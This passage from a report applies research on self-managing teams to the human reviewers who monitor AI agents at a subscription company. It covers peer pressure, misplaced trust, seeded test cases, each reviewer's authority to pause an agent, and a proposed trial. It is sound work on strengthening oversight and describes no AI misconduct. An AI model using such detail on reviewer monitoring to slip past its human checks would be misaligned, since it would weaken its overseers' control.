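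Assigning someone to argue the other side may help. In a 2024 experiment, Chiang and colleagues used a language model as a devil's advocate in group discussions. Groups could rely on the AI more appropriately when the model generated arguments against the AI's recommendation. A review team could give this role to a person, who would look for reasons to refuse.

### Peer pressure and misplaced trust

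Teams without a boss still control their members. James Barker's *Tightening the Iron Cage* (1993) describes a small American electronics manufacturer that replaced its supervisors with self-managing teams. Team members first agreed on shared values, such as delivering on time. They then turned these values into rules about attendance and conduct, which they enforced on one another. One worker said he used to be able to relax when the boss was out of sight, but now the whole team was watching him.

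This is a close study of a single company, so it can't show how often the same thing happens elsewhere, but the danger for reviewers is clear. A team that answers jointly for its queue has a reason to pressure its slowest member, who may be slow because they read the logs that everyone else skims. Pausing an agent also makes work for colleagues, and a reviewer may be more reluctant to annoy four friends than a manager. Each reviewer therefore needs the authority to pause an agent without the team's agreement.

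Teams can also monitor their own work too little. Claus Langfred studied 71 self-managing teams of MBA students for *Too Much of a Good Thing?* (2004). Members who trusted one another more monitored one another's work less. When members also had a lot of individual autonomy, high trust was associated with poorer team performance, probably because nobody noticed when something went wrong. This association was weaker when members worked more closely together.

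Student teams lack the long careers and formal procedures of a workplace, but reviewers fit the risky description well because each judges cases alone and, after a few good months, has good reason to trust the others. The company can rely on random re-reviews and shouldn't try to make reviewers suspicious of one another. A colleague who re-checks a case the software picked isn't accusing anyone.

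### Which tasks suit a team

**Detection** should stay with individuals. Cymek's pairs loafed when they shared responsibility, and groups followed wrong AI advice more often than individuals did. Each reviewer should record a verdict under their own name before discussing the case. The team can still decide who reviews which agents, and its members can be jointly accountable for the total, which can't be seen from any single case.

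Diagnosing why an agent failed is much better suited to a group. Laughlin and colleagues found in 2006 that groups of three to five people solved code-breaking puzzles in fewer attempts than the best of the same number of individuals working alone. Pairs did about as well as the better of two individuals. A person who solves such a puzzle can show the others that the answer is correct, and the same is true of many agent failures. If a reviewer suspects that the agents misread the phrase "within 30 days," the team can test this by running an old case with different wording.

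Groups are worse at diagnosis when each member holds a different piece of the evidence, because people tend to discuss what everyone already knows. In a 2012 meta-analysis of 65 studies, Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups whose members held different clues were eight times less likely to reach the right answer than groups whose members all had the full information. So if five reviewers have each seen one odd refund, somebody should put all five cases on one page before the group discusses the cause.

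**Balancing the load** is the advantage of self-management with the most direct support. The rotating miners coped better with a worsening seam than the men who kept to their own jobs, and the pairs in Whetten's experiment had spare capacity. Reviewers sitting together can notice a struggling colleague and take over some agents sooner than a shift lead watching 20 people could step in. They also know who understands the price-plan agent. But a proud or exhausted reviewer may refuse help, so the automatic limit on open requests should still apply.

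**Learning from failures** requires both a team and people outside it. Tannenbaum and Cerasoli's 2013 meta-analysis of 46 samples found that structured discussions after a task improved performance by about 25 percent on average. Reviewers could spend 20 minutes a week discussing the failures they caught and the seeded cases they missed. Each discussion should end with someone responsible for making a change, because agreeing that the agents' shared instructions are confusing doesn't fix them.

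Such discussions may make the record look worse. In a 1996 study of hospital units, Amy Edmondson found that those with better teamwork and more supportive nurse managers had more recorded drug errors. The most likely explanation is that their staff were more willing to report mistakes. If a self-managing team at the subscription company starts to report twice as many failures, its managers could easily mistake better reporting for worse performance. Seeded cases would help them tell the difference.

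The company could run its own test of self-management. It has 12 groups of five, four on each of three shifts, and could randomly choose six groups to run their own assignments while shift leads run the rest. Both sets would need the same training, screens and feedback. Otherwise the results would be hard to interpret, as they are in the confectionery study. Detecting a rise in the catch rate from 80 to 85 percent would take more than the 19 days calculated earlier, because reviewers in the same group influence one another. The company should also announce at the start when the test will end, because Morgeson and colleagues warn that autonomy is much easier to give than to take back.
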